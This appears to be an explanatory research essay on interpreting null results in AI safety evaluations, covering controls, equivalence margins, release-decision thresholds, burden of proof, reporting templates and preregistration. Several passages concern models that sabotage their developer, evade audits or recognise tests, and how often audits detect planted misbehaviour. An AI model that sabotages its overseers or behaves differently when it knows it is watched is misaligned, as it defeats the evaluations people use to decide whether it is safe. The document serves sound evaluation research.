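Anthropic cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company. It then ran a preliminary study of whether those audits would expose a model that was trying to do so.

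Planted behaviours are more useful for showing that an evaluation is unreliable than for showing that it is reliable. If a procedure misses a crude planted behaviour, its null results on real models deserve little weight. But a procedure that detects the planted behaviour every time may still miss one that arose naturally, so the best an evaluator can do is plant the behaviour by several methods and report the lowest detection rate.

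### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a system known not to have the property, or one in which nothing has changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used one in *Phantom Gains* to study whether a model can improve by training on its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy, so any change recorded in the copy had to be an artefact.

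When the unchanged model was retested on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer to each, it appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain it for six. The researchers also checked a common measure of new ability, the share of previously unsolved problems that a model solves at least once after training. The unchanged model had failed to solve 25 competition problems in 128 attempts each. In a second set of 128 attempts, it solved 7 of them, a rate of 0.28 without any training.

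Each of the seven was a single lucky answer, so requiring two correct answers reduced the false rate to zero in that comparison. Xu and colleagues had 11 evaluations of the untrained model, because each of their training experiments began with one. Across all 110 ordered pairs of these evaluations, the stricter rule still gave a false rate of 0.058, so relying on a single control comparison would have been misleading. One self-training method had scored 0.048, no better than an unchanged model.

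They also checked how many repeated evaluations this estimate needs. With four of the 11 evaluations, it ranged from 0.022 to 0.098, depending on which four they used. With nine, it stayed within 0.02 of the estimate from all 11. Nine may still be too few in general, since any nine of the 11 share most of their data with the full set and are bound to produce a similar estimate.

The study also included a positive control, a copy of the model trained on a stronger model's answers. On 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, this copy improved on 8 to 11, depending on the training run, compared with 0 to 2 for the self-trained models. The evaluation could therefore detect improvement on such problems, which makes the self-trained models' near-zero result informative. The original model had never solved ten of the 22 problems in 1,408 attempts. On those ten, with training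 runs combined, the counts were 5 for the positive control and 2 for the self-trained models. This difference was not significant (p = 0.35), so the comparison is inconclusive for those problems.

Repeating an evaluation can't replace controls if the repeat uses the same faulty code. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, describe a pipeline that sent the model the correct answers along with the questions. A replication didn't reveal the mistake, because every request contained the answers. They later inserted known defects into a pipeline one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could assess, a repeat reproduced the distorted result and so appeared to confirm it.

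### A control for an equivalence claim

A claim that several systems are equivalent can be checked by including a system known to be different, which should fail the equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared designs for a language model that routes each piece of text to a few of its many small subnetworks, or "experts". Five routing designs passed all ten pairwise equivalence tests, with a margin of 0.03 in the model's prediction loss. A conventional router with more than five times as many routing parameters had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the five, which is outside the margin.

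The control shows that the evaluation could detect a difference of about that size (p < 0.001), but the control's difference fell outside the margin by only 0.003. The intervals for the other comparisons typically extended 0.008 to either side. If this one was similar, it is quite possible that the true difference was just inside the margin.

The margin may also be too wide for the question. Ternovtsii and Bilak estimate that most of the conventional router's advantage comes from its extra parameters and that the routing mechanism itself gives an improvement of about 1.2%. That corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.012, so a control that differed only in its routing mechanism would probably have counted as equivalent.

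### How much evidence a decision needs

How much evidence a null result must provide depends on how likely the danger was beforehand and how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Kaur derives the requirement from expected losses. Let O₀ be the odds before the evaluation that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable. The odds after the evaluation are O₀Λ, where Λ is again the likelihood ratio of the result for an unsafe model against an acceptable one.

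Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe | result) × cost of a missed danger ≤ P(acceptable | result) × cost of a needless delay.

If L is the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a needless delay, rearranging gives O₀Λ ≤ 1/L. The evidence is therefore strong enough when

Λ ≤ 1/(L × O₀).

Suppose a regulator considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. Λ must then be 0.01 or less, so the result has to be at least 100 times as probable for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. Kaur applies this to independent prompts with no failures, where the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one. The regulator needs 915 prompts if the unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts, 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. Starting from odds of 1 to 10 halves these numbers.

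The same threshold applies to audits. An audit with a 58% detection rate and no false alarms gives a Λ of 0.42 when it finds nothing, so reaching 0.01 takes six clean audits. At a 22% detection rate, it takes 19. These counts hold only if the audits are independent, which they won't be if they share a blind spot.

When L × O₀ is 1 or less, the formula allows release without any test. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the related point that current alignment assessments aren't critical because recent models seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway, but that later decisions may depend on such assessments much more. An evaluator should therefore publish L and O₀ with the result. Both are judgements, and a reader who thinks the danger was ten times as likely can then see that the evidence has to be ten times as strong.

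### Who has to prove what

Evaluators often build a burden of proof into the analysis without saying so. If a developer releases a model unless a test shows a significant increase in harm, the burden is to show harm. If the developer releases it only after ruling out an increase as large as the margin, the burden is to show safety. The table gives the chance of release under each rule in the monitoring example, with a margin of 4 points.

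| Rule | True effect of the notice | 200 scenarios per condition | 720 scenarios per condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release unless the test shows harm | 4-point rise | 68% | 20% |
| Release unless the test shows harm | None | 98% | 98% |
| Release only if the test rules out a 4-point rise | 4-point rise | 5% | 5% |
| Release only if the test rules out a 4-point rise | None | 52% | 94% |

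When critics have to prove harm, a developer gains by running a small evaluation, because it will rarely find anything. Developers who have to prove safety have a reason to run a better evaluation, since a small one would delay even a harmless model. They also control the model and can usually pay for more testing, whereas the people who would be harmed often can't. Kaur compares this with medicine, where regulators once took a lack of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety and began to require adequately powered trials after disasters such as thalidomide.

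The argument for requiring proof of harm is that nobody can prove the absence of every conceivable harm. Critics can always name another one, and some harms are too rare for any feasible test to rule out. A rule requiring proof of safety would therefore block every model, including those that fix known faults in the versions already in use. Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the new models.

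When a severe harm is reasonably plausible, I think whoever claims the system is safe should have to show it. For the many minor or far-fetched harms, it makes more sense to wait for some evidence of harm. The decision formula gives much the same division, because the evidence of safety it requires grows with both how harmful a missed danger would be and its prior odds. When a harm is severe but too rare to test for, developers need another kind of evidence, such as limits on what the model can access.

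### Two reporting standards

Singh proposes a five-line standard for claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net difference.
4. Give the sample size and the size required.
5. Release the output for every item.

Kaur's template for red-team null results has 22 fields, which a developer fills in once for each model and category of harm. The two standards suit different claims:

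| | Singh's five lines | Kaur's template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Two models are interchangeable | A model rarely or never causes a particular harm |
| Set before the result | Margin | Minimum detectable effect |
| Sample | Items used and items required | Unit of analysis, answers per prompt, effective sample size |
| Evidence | Equivalence test and churn | Exact counts, upper bounds, likelihood ratio |
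| Ability to find the effect | Sample size only | Also detection rates on unsafe and acceptable systems |
| Relation to real use | Not covered | Similarity to real prompts, results on reworded requests and new attacks |
| Item-level results | Required | Not required |

Singh's standard is easy to adopt because the evaluator already has nearly everything it requires. Singh illustrates it with the two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The usual report would contain only their accuracies and the gap between them. The fuller report adds the margin, the churn, an interval from −2.24 to +1.34 points and the shortfall in items. But the example omits the result of the equivalence test, which the second line of the standard requires.

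The template asks for much more, and Kaur's claim that laboratories already have the necessary data seems optimistic. For instance, to estimate how often a red team "breaks" an acceptable system, laboratories need a system they know is acceptable. Kaur acknowledges that this rate is hard to measure and suggests using an upper bound. I would add item-level outputs, where safe to release, and a measure of how often the model recognised the test, which neither standard includes.

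Current practice falls well short of the template. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly related the trials were.

One of the nine, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, shows why the unit of analysis matters. It reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in 4 cases out of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five bad responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card doesn't give the number of bad responses needed to calculate the exact rate.

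### Preregistration and unpublished results

In a *preregistration*, researchers record their hypotheses, margin, sample size and analysis before they see the results, usually in a time-stamped public registry. Preregistration is mostly recommended to prevent false positives, but it matters just as much when the researchers would prefer a null result. If an effect is real and each of five independent analyses has 80% power, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them misses it. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer who can choose the grader, subgroup or stopping point after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding a reassuring one.

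Singh committed in the preregistration not to interpret a failure to find a difference as equivalence. Xu and Chen preregistered four studies and reported every primary endpoint and every deviation. In the fourth study, they did not record one set of file fingerprints before the first replication run, so they presented all of that study's results as descriptive. Preregistration lets readers see which choices came before the results, but it can't make a weak evaluation sensitive.

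Unpublished null results distort what other researchers believe. Suppose many laboratories run the monitoring evaluation with 200 scenarios per condition, and the true rise is 4 points. Only about a third of them will find a significant difference. If only those laboratories publish, the average published rise will be about 7 points. A laboratory that plans its next evaluation to detect a 7-point rise will then use too few scenarios to detect a 4-point one.

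Developers may have the opposite incentive and publish only their null results. If a red team has a 50% chance of finding a fault in an unsafe model, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five independent campaigns will find nothing. A published null result is therefore almost worthless if readers don't know how many other campaigns the developer ran. Registering each campaign before it begins would solve this problem, provided the developer also has to report every result.

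### Wording the conclusion

*Communicating evidence*, a guide from OES, a US government team that evaluates policies, distinguishes "no meaningful effect" from "inconclusive". One of its methods estimates the minimum detectable effect as 2.8 times the observed standard error. If that is larger than the smallest effect of interest, the result probably can't support a claim of no meaningful effect.

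That rule can be too strict once the data have been collected. In the monitoring example, the 95% interval of ±4.7 points excludes a difference of 6 points, but with a margin of 6 the rule would count the result as inconclusive, because the minimum detectable effect by this method is 6.6 points. The wording of the result should therefore be based on the interval.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) words a null result carefully. It tested whether superficial cues change the decisions of models used as safety guards. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the effect of one cue was 0.00 points, with an interval from −3.13 to 3.17. The paper says such ranges "do not prove equivalence", but notes that effects as large as those in another model, Haiku, did not appear. Xu and colleagues are similarly careful in reporting a test of whether self-training makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests.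 Three repeats gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and they concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

Before publishing a null result, an evaluator can go through this checklist:

- State the claim, the margin and the unit of analysis, and say when you chose them.
- Give exact counts and an interval that allows for related trials.
- Report how often the full procedure found positive controls, including weak ones, and how often it raised a false alarm on negative controls.
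- Report grader errors, signs that the model recognised the test, and any subgroups or opposing influences that you examined.
- List every evaluation you ran for the claim, published or not, and every departure from the plan.

The conclusion can then take one of three forms, shown here with invented results:

- **Supported absence:** "In 4,000 scenarios per condition, the notice raised misbehaviour by 0.1 points (90% interval −0.8 to +1.0), within the 2-point margin we set in advance, and the same procedure detected a planted 2-point rise in 56 of 60 control runs."
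- **Bounded effect:** "We observed no difference in 200 scenarios per condition, and the 95% interval excludes a rise of more than 4.7 points in scenarios of this kind, but not a smaller one."
- **Inconclusive:** "The model did not misbehave in 20 autonomous tasks, but our procedure found only 3 of 10 planted cases, so we cannot say whether the notice affects such tasks."
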